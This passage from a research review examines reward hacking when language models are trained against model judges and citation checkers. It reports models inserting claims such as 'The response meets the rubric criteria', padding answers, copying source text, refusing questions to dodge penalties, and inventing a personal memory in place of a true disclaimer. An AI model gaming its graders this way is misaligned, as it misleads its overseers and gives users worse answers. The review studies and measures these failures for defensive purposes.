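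The agent was better at identifying when a problem began than what it was. One version placed the onset of self-praise in health answers within one step of the reference but labelled the habit a "format template". A more serious limitation for practical use is that the test left out the two unhacked settings, so it did not measure how often the agent raises false alarms. A developer therefore could not tell how much to trust an alert from a run that may be healthy. The planted habits also leave countable phrases or layouts, which a subtly unsupported claim may not.

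### Self-praise that nobody planted in the judge

CHERRL's bonus is simpler than a natural bias because it is all or nothing and does not depend on the question. It is worth half of a perfect rubric score, and evidence from another group suggests that a real judge can reward self-praise that much.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained small models to answer science questions without searching and compared two ways of preparing them for rubric training. In one, the small model imitated complete answers by a larger model that was given the rubric and told to maximise the score. In the other, the small model wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's predictions for each next token. After either preparation, the models trained on an ordinary rubric reward with no bonus.

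By step 600, a keyword search flagged claims of correctness or of meeting the rubric in 75.2% of answers from the first kind of model and 1.7% from the second. One question required a derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, which describes how particles spread over energy levels. The first model's answer contained claims that it included the derivation and was at least 7,000 words long, along with the sentence "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks and gave 0.648 to an answer from the second model that set out actual formulas.

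The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, telling it to ignore such claims and to quote the text that met each criterion. The average score across all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Only three quarters of the answers were regraded, so those lost about 0.57 on average, more than CHERRL's bonus of 0.5.

Part of that loss may come from stricter grading in general. The other model's score fell by only 0.005, but this is weak evidence against that explanation, because unflagged answers kept their old scores and hardly any of its answers were flagged. When GPT-4o-mini graded every answer on a separate test set under similarly strict rules, the scores of the two kinds of model differed by only 0.01 to 0.05. The very large drop may therefore be specific to the judge or to that point in training.

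The small model probably picked up the habit by imitating the larger one. The larger model's answers were meant to score highly and may have included claims of compliance alongside the real content. The small model would then have copied these claims, and training would have amplified them. This may be why self-praise was so common here by step 600, when CHERRL's policy had only recently begun to use it. Changing the larger model's instruction did not solve the problem. *OPD Before RL* reports a second run in which the larger model was told only to write a complete answer. The trained model then drifted into outlines that described what an answer should contain, such as "Provide a quantitative example", without supplying it. By step 896, a search for such outlines flagged 42.6% of the answers, and regrading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

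### Does training make answers more confident?

Self-praise is the closest feature in these experiments to a confident tone, but it is a poor substitute. A report can call itself rigorous while hedging every finding, or present one field trial of heat pumps as settled fact without praising itself. CHERRL's "tone" feature is even less similar, since a friendly closing doesn't express certainty.

The closest direct measurement comes from a study of moral arguments. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model on dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments per prompt and judged their quality itself by comparing them in pairs. A penalty discouraged long answers.

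The model's language became more decisive. Between the first and second pass through the dilemmas, its use of "must" and "should" rose by about one standard deviation, or about a quarter of a standard deviation after correcting for answer length. Words that introduce a reason or a concession, such as "because" and "even if", became rarer. Among the features that changed consistently across training runs, "must" and "should" were most strongly linked to the reward, which suggests that the judge's preference helped drive the change. But "may" and "might" also became more common, so the model did not simply stop hedging.

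On everyday advice questions, the share of indirect answers fell from 25.5% to 6.2% by the model's own scoring, but by only 10.6 points when scored by a larger judge that took no part in training. The model also changed its verdict less often when the options appeared in reverse order, in 6.6% of ambiguous cases instead of 14.3%. However, its accuracy on a test that asks for the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues thus found that the model's answers became more decisive without becoming better, as one would fear from a report writer. But they found this in a task where "must" is a natural word and there are no sources to check.

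Huang and colleagues give one pair of answers that illustrates the same risk. Asked when it had felt most alive, the original model replied that it had no personal experiences, while the trained model described the third day of a solo trek through the Swiss Alps. They present this as a success in human-like style, and their style rubric did reward specific, sensory details. In adopting that style, the trained model replaced a true disclaimer with an invented memory, though one chosen example cannot establish a trend.

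No published study appears to have measured whether report-writing agents make more confident-sounding claims as they train on a judge's score. A study could take reports from successive stages of training, record how certain each claim sounds and check how well its sources support it. If claims came to sound more certain without being better supported, and the training judge gave higher scores to more certain wording of the same claims, that would be direct evidence that the agents were exploiting the judge's preference for certainty.

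## Re-scoring trained models with judges they were not trained on

To find out how much of a gain is real, researchers score the same answers with both the training judge and a held-out judge. They use this comparison because an ordinary judge has no planted bonus that they could subtract from its scores. A real improvement should raise both scores, but if the policy has only learned to exploit the training judge's weaknesses, the held-out score should stay flat, provided the held-out judge doesn't share those weaknesses.

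Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, have re-scored trained models in more detail than anyone else so far. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer medical and science questions without searching. The grading rubrics came from an automatically generated public collection. They did four main training runs, one for each combination of subject and judge (weak or strong), with otherwise identical settings. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, a common choice because it is cheap. The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers for evaluation only.

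The two training judges differed mainly in how generous they were. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini gave credit when the panel's majority did not in 10.3% of all judgments on medical criteria and 19.8% of those on science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B did so in 4.8% and 5.5%, respectively.

### Counting undeserved credit

A rising score under the weak judge mixes real improvement with judge errors. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at what the policy had just gained. Every 25 training steps they had the model answer the same 300 test questions, and they noted which criteria the training judge now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

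$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, N_k \, J_k}{\sum_k w_k \, N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and $J_k$ is 1 if the panel unanimously rejects it. The sums run over all criteria of all test questions.

Suppose the training judge credits none of the three positive criteria for the heat-pump report at one checkpoint and all three at the next. All three members of the panel agree that the report now explains the loss of efficiency (weight 5), one accepts the comparison of running costs (weight 3), and none accepts the passage on defrost cycles (weight 2). The exploitation rate is 2/10, or 20%, because all three members reject only the passage on defrost cycles. If a majority were enough to reject a credit, the cost comparison would count too, and the rate would be 50%.

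| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Strong | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the weak-judge runs, most of the policy's new credits were ones that no panel member would have given. The untrained model met only about a quarter of the medical criteria by the panel's count, which helps explain the high starting values. With so few criteria met, a judge that wrongly credits a tenth of all criteria is wrong about a large share of the credits it gives.

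The rate can also rise without the policy getting better at fooling its judge. Some credits are new only because a freshly sampled answer happened to be worded differently, and these make up more of the new credits once real improvement stops. The score curves are therefore needed as well, and they point to hacking. In medicine, the panel's score for the weak-judge policy rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and then fell to 0.360 by step 450, while the training judge's score peaked at or just before the end. In science, the panel's score levelled off in the same way. Under the strong judge, the panel's score and the training judge's score rose together.

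Using a larger policy did not reduce exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under the weak judge with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These models earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

HealthBench provided a test outside the training data, with physician-written rubrics and GPT-4.1 as the grader. The weak-judge policy rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper reports this loss as 25% of the gain, but the reported scores give about a fifth. The strong-judge policy reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. Despite its reward hacking, the weak-judge policy still ended up better than the untrained model. Stopping at step 200 would have kept its best version, but the weak judge's score gave no reason to stop then.

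### What the judges credited by mistake

In 53,447 cases across the four runs, the training judge gave credit but no judge on the panel did. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe each error in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. Nearly all of the cases involved one of three kinds of error.

The most common error, at 36.0%, is giving full credit for a *partly met compound criterion*. Suppose a criterion requires the heat-pump report to compare running costs with those of a gas boiler and to state the electricity price it assumes. The report makes the comparison but never mentions a price, and the judge still gives full credit. The grading prompt told the judge to withhold credit unless every part was met, so a plain instruction was not enough to prevent the error.

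In another 34.6% of cases, the judge counted *implied content as stated*. For example, a criterion might require the report to say that some houses need a backup heater in extreme cold. The report only advises buyers to size the system for the coldest week of the year, but the judge marks the criterion as met. In about half of these cases, the required claim was missing, and in the rest, the report made the claim but left out a reason or qualification that the criterion also required.

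The remaining 29.4% are cases of *loose matching*. If a criterion requires the answer to say that efficiency falls by half between 7 °C and −15 °C, a judge may accept the remark that cold weather affects efficiency. In most of these cases (21.1% of the total), the judge checked only whether the answer was on the right topic, which is a form of keyword matching that nobody planted.

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds of error were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from the difficulty of grading against a rubric rather than one model's blind spots. However, the same two models described and sorted all the cases, which may have made the proportions look more alike than they are.

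### A stopping signal without a judge

Many developers could not afford to have three frontier models grade every criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper diagnostic, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the probabilities that the policy assigns to text.

First, the policy receives each question together with its rubric and writes ten answers. The software then computes how probable the policy finds each of those answers, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without it. The gap is the difference in average log-probability per token:

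$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\left(\ell^{\text{without rubric}} - \ell^{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

If an answer has an average log-probability of −1.1 without the rubric and −0.7 with it, its gap is −0.4. The gap is negative on average because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric available. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's writing without the rubric becomes more like its writing with it. Rubric training should achieve roughly this, since users don't supply a rubric.

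In each of the four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 across checkpoints. Under the weak judge, it stopped closing in mid-training and then stayed flat or widened. The gap was always smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. For the medical policies of all three sizes, stopping training where the gap was smallest would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's peak. Longer answers don't explain the pattern, because answers grew most under the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing.

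In the same experiment, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 on the medical questions when the rubric was in its prompt, compared with 0.25 without it. Training against the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The model could apparently already meet most of the criteria and mainly didn't know what they were. Some of the 0.75 may come from restating the criteria, which a panel that only checks criteria could hardly penalise.

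That also limits the diagnostic. It measures how close the policy's answers are to ones written for the rubric, so it can show that training with a weak judge has stopped improving the policy, but not that the rubric rewards the wrong things.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the final policy of the strong-judge medical run with the untrained model on 500 questions. The panel of three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it judged quality without them. Excluding questions that were tied under either method raises the latter share to 82%. Each judge alone preferred the untrained model on 68% to 73% of questions, so the result does not depend on any one of them.

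The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over the same training. Training with a stronger judge reduced the decline in quality but did not eliminate it. When GPT-5.4 judged the answers without a rubric, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. The strict definition in *Correlated Proxies* requires the final policy to be worse than the original, so whether these runs meet it depends on the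 choice of true reward. The policies improved on the panel's rubric scores, but all four got worse on its overall ratings.

The rubrics explain part of this. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of their weight, while criteria that require correctness or the absence of something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The policy improved most on the easiest criteria. It met 60.4% of those that require a safety disclaimer, up from 25.6%, and 58.4% of those that only require mentioning a topic, up from 35.0%. For criteria that require a specific assertion, such as how blood plasma changes in pregnancy, the share rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%, although they carried half of the total weight. This pattern is consistent with the argument in *Scoring Higher, Answering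 Worse* that a weighted sum favours whatever is easy to meet.

The fall in factual correctness is harder to interpret. Over training, the answers contained more claims and more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question from different stages of training, because hard questions have both fewer met criteria and more errors, which makes comparisons across questions misleading. When an answer met more presence-based criteria, it tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect ones (0.20), but the *share* of incorrect claims was no higher (−0.01). The policy may have made more errors because it made more claims, rather than because each claim was more likely to be wrong.

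That lowered the mark under the rubric-free judges' instructions. The correctness mark depended on the number of errors, with 5 out of 7 for one or two false claims and 1 for five or more, so an answer twice as long with the same error rate would score lower. The judges were also told to score an answer that listed many items with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one. Many readers of medical advice would agree with that. But the judges were "rubric-free" only in that they did not see the question's own criteria. Their general criteria favoured short answers more than the training rubrics did.

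The same trained model did much less badly on HealthBench questions. The rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model on 57% of these questions, excluding ties, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Length is a more likely reason for the smaller effect than HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which Mahmoud and colleagues link to it. Answers grew to 1.7 times their original length on these questions, compared with 2.8 times on the others. The rubrics cannot explain the ratings, because the model never trained on them and the rubric-free judges did not see them.

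Other groups have since found similar trade-offs. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) used the same 1-to-7 scale to compare a policy rewarded for covering a rubric with one trained on the paper's own reward. The rubric-trained policy scored 2.64 points lower on conciseness, 1.30 lower on relevance and 0.76 lower on factual correctness, and was no more complete. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) split rubrics for chat, science and medicine into separate qualities and found that scores for some qualities fell steadily while the total score rose. In these experiments, a developer could have seen the losses without a second judge by plotting each quality separately.

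### How much longer the answers get

Answers already grew longer in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which predates rubric training and uses a reward model to give the scores. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that training a 7-billion-parameter model this way lengthened its answers on web questions, technical questions and dialogue.

"A Long Way to Go" measured how much of the gain in reward from training came from longer answers. It grouped answers by length, in bands of 20 tokens, and compared the trained model's answers with the original model's within each band. Only 2% of the gain remained on web questions, 27% on dialogue and 53% on technical questions. It then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. On web questions, model judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's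 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training.

Length was not all that mattered, though. The length-trained answers averaged 118 tokens, about half the 230 from ordinary training. When Singhal and colleagues instead sampled eight answers from the original model and kept the longest, the results averaged 141 tokens, longer than the length-trained answers, but judges did not prefer them to the original model's usual answers. They suggest that a penalty for drifting from the original model stopped the policy from reaching the target length by repeating itself, so it had to be more descriptive.

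Rubrics were partly meant to avoid this, but answers have also grown longer when models are trained with rubrics. This fits the earlier argument that criteria that check for the presence of content put almost no penalty on extra text. Two further measurements come from quite different tasks. *SERPO* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on open-ended questions, using rubrics that change during training. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* (2026) trained a model to write records for checking X-ray reports.

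| Task | Source | Length before and after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions, human preferences | Singhal and colleagues | 100 → 230 tokens | 2.3× |
| Technical questions, upvotes | Singhal and colleagues | 203 → 257 tokens | 1.3× |
| Dialogue, synthetic preferences | Singhal and colleagues | 59 → 94 tokens | 1.6× |
| Medicine, weak judge | Mahmoud and colleagues | – | 4.1× |
| Medicine, strong judge | Mahmoud and colleagues | 2,086 → 5,778 characters | 2.8× |
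| Science, weak judge | Mahmoud and colleagues | – | 2.4× |
| Science, strong judge | Mahmoud and colleagues | – | 1.6× |
| Open questions, evolving rubrics | *SERPO* | ends near 1,300 tokens | 1.4× |
| X-ray records, second run | *Unmentioned Checklist Findings* | 422 → 498 tokens | 1.2× |
| X-ray records, third run | *Unmentioned Checklist Findings* | 411 → 597 tokens | 1.5× |

These figures come from different models with different length limits, so they don't show that rubrics cause more growth than human preferences do. Comparisons within a study are more informative. In both of Mahmoud's subjects, answers lengthened more under the weak judge. In *SERPO*, when the rubrics didn't evolve, answers reached 2.29 times the original length and scored lower than with the full method.

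Training does not always make outputs longer, either. In another X-ray run with the same reward, the records shrank to 167 tokens before recovering to 414. The health model in *Health-SCORE* ended up writing about half as much as before.

The evidence is thinner for full research agents. The average response length of *O-Researcher* (2026), a deep-research agent that the phone maker OPPO trained partly on a judge's ratings, rose steadily during training. Its developers took this to mean that it had learned to write more detailed reports. That may be right, but padding would also make the responses longer.

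*AgentCPM-Report* (2026) measures length in rounds of expansion rather than words. Before reinforcement learning, its agent usually stopped within 6 rounds of deepening its draft. Afterwards, it tended to continue for 6 to 15. The developers then forced it to expand a fixed number of times and scored the results. As the number of rounds increased, scores for comprehensiveness and insight rose by nearly 6 points before levelling off, and the trained agent stopped at about the best depth. But comprehensiveness is also the one quality that improved in Mahmoud's medical run, so it is the least useful measure for detecting padding.

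### A gain that held up

Re-scoring does not always expose hacking. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite users' questions into better search queries. Part of the reward depended on whether the search returned passages with the right answer. The rest came from a judge with a four-part rubric based on experts' explanations of why some rewrites work better than others.

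Training might have taught the models to exploit the judge that rewarded them, so two other judges rated the final answers without the rubric. At each of two search depths, both judges rated all three versions trained with the rubric above the one trained on the retrieval reward alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating rose from 0.743 to 0.755 with three retrieved passages and from 0.753 to 0.762 with ten.

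Those gains are small, and the policy wrote only the search query. A separate model, which training did not change, wrote the answer under an instruction to be concise, so self-praise or extra topics in the policy's output could not reach the final judges directly. Those judges also had the correct answer. The rubric judge's score was added to a retrieval check, so a query that sounded good but found nothing would lose most of its reward. None of these protections apply when a deep-research agent writes the report itself for a judge without a reference answer. The experiment shows that rubric rewards can produce real gains in a set-up where most of the usual ways to exploit them were blocked.

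### Can a panel of models stand in for the truth?

Everything that Mahmoud and colleagues call undeserved is undeserved according to three language models. To test the panel, they compared its verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject. They used macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies the met criteria and the unmet ones, with 100 as a perfect score:

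| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel and the strong training judge each agree with the experts about as well as experts agree with each other on comparable benchmarks. So when the panel unanimously rejects a credit that this judge gave, there is no clear reason to assume the panel is right. The 15% to 28% exploitation rates under the strong judge may include a good deal of ordinary disagreement between equally good graders. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because all three panel members must reject a credit, but that holds only if unanimous rejections are nearly always correct. The contrast between the judges is better supported, because a panel error rate common to every run would not make the exploitation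 rate climb only under GPT-4o-mini.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also tracks a training judge against a stronger held-out one, makes a similar argument in general terms: a fixed bias in either judge moves its whole curve up or down, so it cannot create or hide a growing gap between the curves. This holds for a constant bias, but the effect of a preference for long answers grows if the answers keep getting longer. If both judges have that preference, their scores will rise together, and the gap will not reveal the hacking.

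Adding judges helps less than one might expect from their number. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on faulty graders, cites a finding that nine frontier models make such similar errors that they are equivalent to about two independent judges. The three models in Mahmoud's panel may still make the same mistakes even though separate companies built them. Bansal and colleagues took their two judges' disagreement, about 0.12 per question, as a sign that the judges scored independently. But at least 0.10 of that disagreement arises because one judge gave higher marks than the other throughout, and judges can differ in this way while being fooled by the same answers.

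*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a worst case for re-scoring. Policies trained on judges that reason before they score were rated highly by a stronger "gold-standard" judge, but they earned those ratings with text that misled both the training judges and the gold-standard judge. The text also did well on the Arena-Hard benchmark. The training judges had learned from the gold-standard judge's own reasoning, which makes shared weaknesses especially likely. Still, a developer who looked only at the held-out score would have concluded that training had worked.

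Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than disagreement. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), one training method still beat a fixed-rubric method by 3.4 to 13.0 points on chat and writing tests when GPT-4.1 re-scored the same models. The lead is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of the first judge, but both judges may give higher scores for the same superficial features.

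*Autorubric* (2026) reports a gain that was smaller under a second judge. After training, the number of perfect answers to 81 instruction-following prompts rose from 21 to 30 according to the training judge, but from 25 to 26 according to the second. The second judge graded newly generated answers, so part of the difference between the two gains may be chance.

Mahmoud's experiment had only one training run per setting, so chance could also have affected its results. A more important gap is that people checked the panel on answers by older GPT-4 models, not on answers by a policy trained for hundreds of steps to score well with a judge. No one compared the trained and untrained answers that the rubric-free judges rated. A few hundred such comparisons by doctors would show whether the longer answers are worse for readers.

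Mahmoud's panel, like the training judge, had only the question, the answer and the criteria. Three such models could agree that a research report supports its figures and all be wrong, because none of them has checked the sources.

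## Experiments with rewards for citations and source support

Many developers add a separate citation reward that checks the report against the text the agent retrieved.

Suppose the heat-pump report states that efficiency falls by half between 7 °C and −15 °C and cites two pages for this, a field trial that gives the figure and a manufacturer's home page that doesn't. *Citation recall* measures whether the cited pages together support the sentence, so here it is perfect. *Citation precision* measures the share of citations that bear on the claim, so here it is one half. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-Grained Rewards* (2024) was an early attempt to train on such measures, alongside a reward for correct answers.

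A simpler reward ignores the links and measures *faithfulness*, the share of an answer's sentences that the retrieved passages support. A small model, called a checker, estimates the probability that the passages support a given sentence. Other developers build citations into a rubric. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues) rewards search agents for comprehensive reasoning, factual grounding and connected evidence, because rewarding only the final answer often led to shortcuts and hallucinations. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers need to know how capable and biased a model judge is before they can trust its scores in training.

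Rewards for citations and source support catch some citation problems better than others. A copied sentence passes a support check because it matches its source. Padding passes if the reward depends only on whether some cited page supports the sentence. Any check that looks up the cited work should catch a fabricated reference, but a judge that merely counts references would give it credit. Training experiments have shown directly that rewarding support can lead to copying. The evidence on padding is limited to brief accounts of rewards that developers abandoned, and nobody has yet shown that a reward caused the fabrication found in released models.

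### Why copying raises the score

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied retrieval-augmented generation, with models that answer a question in about a paragraph from passages supplied with the question. This task is much simpler than deep research because the model does not choose what to search for or read.

A sentence counts as copied if at least half of its words are in verbatim runs of five or more words from the passages, and as authored otherwise. In answers from untrained models, the checker found authored sentences unsupported 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones, on average. The ratio is even larger in an existing set of answers with human labels, where 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones were labeled unsupported.

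This difference makes copying profitable. Let $\rho$ be the share of an answer's sentences that are copied, $s_c$ the share of copied sentences that the passages support and $s_a$ the same share for authored sentences. The faithfulness reward is the average of the two rates, weighted by how many sentences there are of each kind:

$$R = \rho\, s_c + (1-\rho)\, s_a = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

Suppose the passages support 80% of the sentences a model writes itself and 95% of those it copies. If it copies three sentences in ten, the reward is 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.845. If it copies eight in ten, the reward rises to 0.92, although its own sentences are no more reliable than before. To reach 0.92 while copying only three in ten, the model would have to more than halve the errors in its own sentences, raising their support rate to about 91%.

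Pham and colleagues cite an earlier finding that in search engines that write answers, more precise citations are associated with more copying and lower perceived usefulness. Copying can still help readers who want an exact quotation.

### What happened in training

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, to raise the faithfulness reward. They compared plain GRPO with two common defences and with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without sampling new ones during training. The table shows results on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. A sentence is vacuous if the checker accepts it based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match measures how many of the expected short answers appear in the text.

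| Training | Reward | Exact match | Words | Copy share (%) | Refusals (%) | Vacuous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 74 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| Plain GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 14 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 37 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 56 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 |

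Under plain GRPO, the reward came close to its maximum of 100 while the answers lost much of their content. The copy share nearly doubled even though the model copied fewer words. Multiplying copy share by length gives roughly 29 copied words per answer before training and 10 afterwards. The model raised its score by cutting the words it wrote itself from about 45 per answer to 4.

With presence-based criteria, extra text can raise a report's score but never lower it. A faithfulness reward discourages length, because each added sentence might be unsupported and covering more of the question earns nothing. A model can therefore do best by keeping only its safest sentence. Deep-research agents usually train on a mixture of the two. The rubric would probably prevent such extreme shortening, because a 14-word report would fail nearly every criterion. It would do little against copying, since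 a pasted paragraph can meet a presence-based criterion as well as an original one. Shao and colleagues noticed verbatim copying in DR Tulu, whose reports are long.

In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a medical question-answering model that could search, rewarding it based on a checker's verdicts. With a strong proprietary checker, the model began writing extremely short answers, then avoided searching, and finally its language broke down. A local classifier that gave a more moderate signal produced a better model. Its answers scored 12% higher than the untrained model's on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to reference answers.

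That seems to conflict with Mahmoud's experiments, where the stronger judge did less damage. But Mahmoud's judges used rubrics that rewarded coverage, so a very short answer could not score well with either judge. A checker of individual claims doesn't reward coverage, and a strict one may make saying nothing even more advantageous. Ji and colleagues also found that the same checker gave a moderate signal to one policy and a strong signal to another, and the second policy did not collapse in the same way. Choosing a safe checker therefore requires considering the model it will train.

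### How the defences moved the problem

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which is commonly used to penalize a model for drifting away from its original version, kept the copy share at 39%, almost exactly where it began. But training still favored avoiding risky claims, so the model refused more than twice as many questions and wrote shorter answers with more vacuous sentences.

Pham and colleagues addressed the formula directly with the copy penalty, which subtracted an amount proportional to the copy share. They set its size to the gap $s_c - s_a$, so that on average a copied sentence would earn no more than an authored one. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model declined 64.5% of the questions, and a refusal makes hardly any claims that a checker could reject. Its exact match was also worse than under plain GRPO.

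Training with DPO also increased copying, even when Pham and colleagues used pairs of answers with nearly equal amounts of copying. Balancing the pairs this way reduced the problem, but the copy share still rose from 38.8% to 44.9%.

Pham and colleagues tested four models on five datasets and, with either penalty, found at least one shortcut in about nine in ten of the results. Which shortcut a model took depended on the model as well as the penalty. Averaged over the five datasets, the copy penalty raised refusals to 79.7% in Qwen3.5-9B but only to about 7% in Llama-3.1-8B, which instead wrote shorter answers with more vacuous sentences. The KL penalty made the two Qwen models refuse far more often, whereas the two Llama models copied more. A developer who monitors only the copy share, or only length, could easily miss the shortcut a model takes.

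GRPO itself contributes, because it gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. Among the sentences in the untrained models' answers that training would have changed, GRPO would have reinforced 75.5% of the authored sentences that were supported and not vacuous, 72.0% of the copied sentences, and 58.8% of the vacuous ones.

### Scoring each sentence by itself

Pham and colleagues propose Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), which changes both the reward and the comparison. For each question the policy writes eight answers, and the software splits them into sentences. A sentence earns nothing if it is copied, if the checker would accept it from the question alone, or if the passages don't support it. Any other sentence gets a credit that depends on the checker's probability $p$ that the passages support it:

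$$\phi(p) = \max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right\}$$

The credit is 0 at a probability of 0.5, about 0.58 at 0.75, 0.85 at 0.9 and 1 at a probability of 1. A sentence to which the checker assigns a probability just above 0.5 therefore gets much less credit than one with a probability near 1.

Next, the software takes each sentence's credit, subtracts the mean credit of all sentences in all eight answers, and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does with whole answers. If the eight heat-pump answers contain 40 sentences, of which ten earn 0.8 and thirty earn nothing, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.35. Each of the ten then gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each of the others about −0.6. Every token gets its sentence's advantage. If any sentence in the group earns credit, a copied sentence gets a negative advantage, however good the rest of its answer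 is.

The next table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over the five datasets, three of which weren't used in training. The error rate is the share of authored sentences that a held-out model, Gemma-4-31B, judged unsupported. A second held-out model counted the supported authored sentences. "Sentence reward" is a simpler method that also scores sentences separately but doesn't test for copying or vacuity.

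| Training | Error rate (%) | Supported authored sentences | Copy share (%) | Words | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 2.2 | 28.1 | 97 | 4.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9 | 2.0 | 27.2 | 83 | 23.3 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.9 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 29 | 79.7 |
| Sentence reward | 3.1 | 2.2 | 30.9 | 92 | 11.8 |
| ASC | 2.9 | 3.0 | 22.2 | 109 | 0.2 |

The copy penalty had by far the lowest error rate, but mostly because the model seldom answered. Across all four models and five datasets, ASC reduced the error rate by a median of 38% and increased supported authored sentences by a median of 46%. It did so without more copying, vacuity or refusals than in the original model.

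Human annotators confirmed the fall in errors on a smaller sample of 250 questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, finding 33.2% of the sentences unsupported before ASC and 24.8% after it. The evidence that ASC improves overall quality is weaker. Blind annotators preferred the ASC answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original in 12, a difference that could be due to chance. Two model judges rated the ASC and original answers about equally good, but they rated the answers from both penalty methods below the original model's, although all these methods had raised the faithfulness reward.

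Removing parts of ASC brought some of the shortcuts back. Without the copying test, Qwen3.5-9B's copy share rose to 33.3%. With a single advantage per answer, the error rate rose on four of the five datasets. Both parts seem to matter, though these were mostly single runs.

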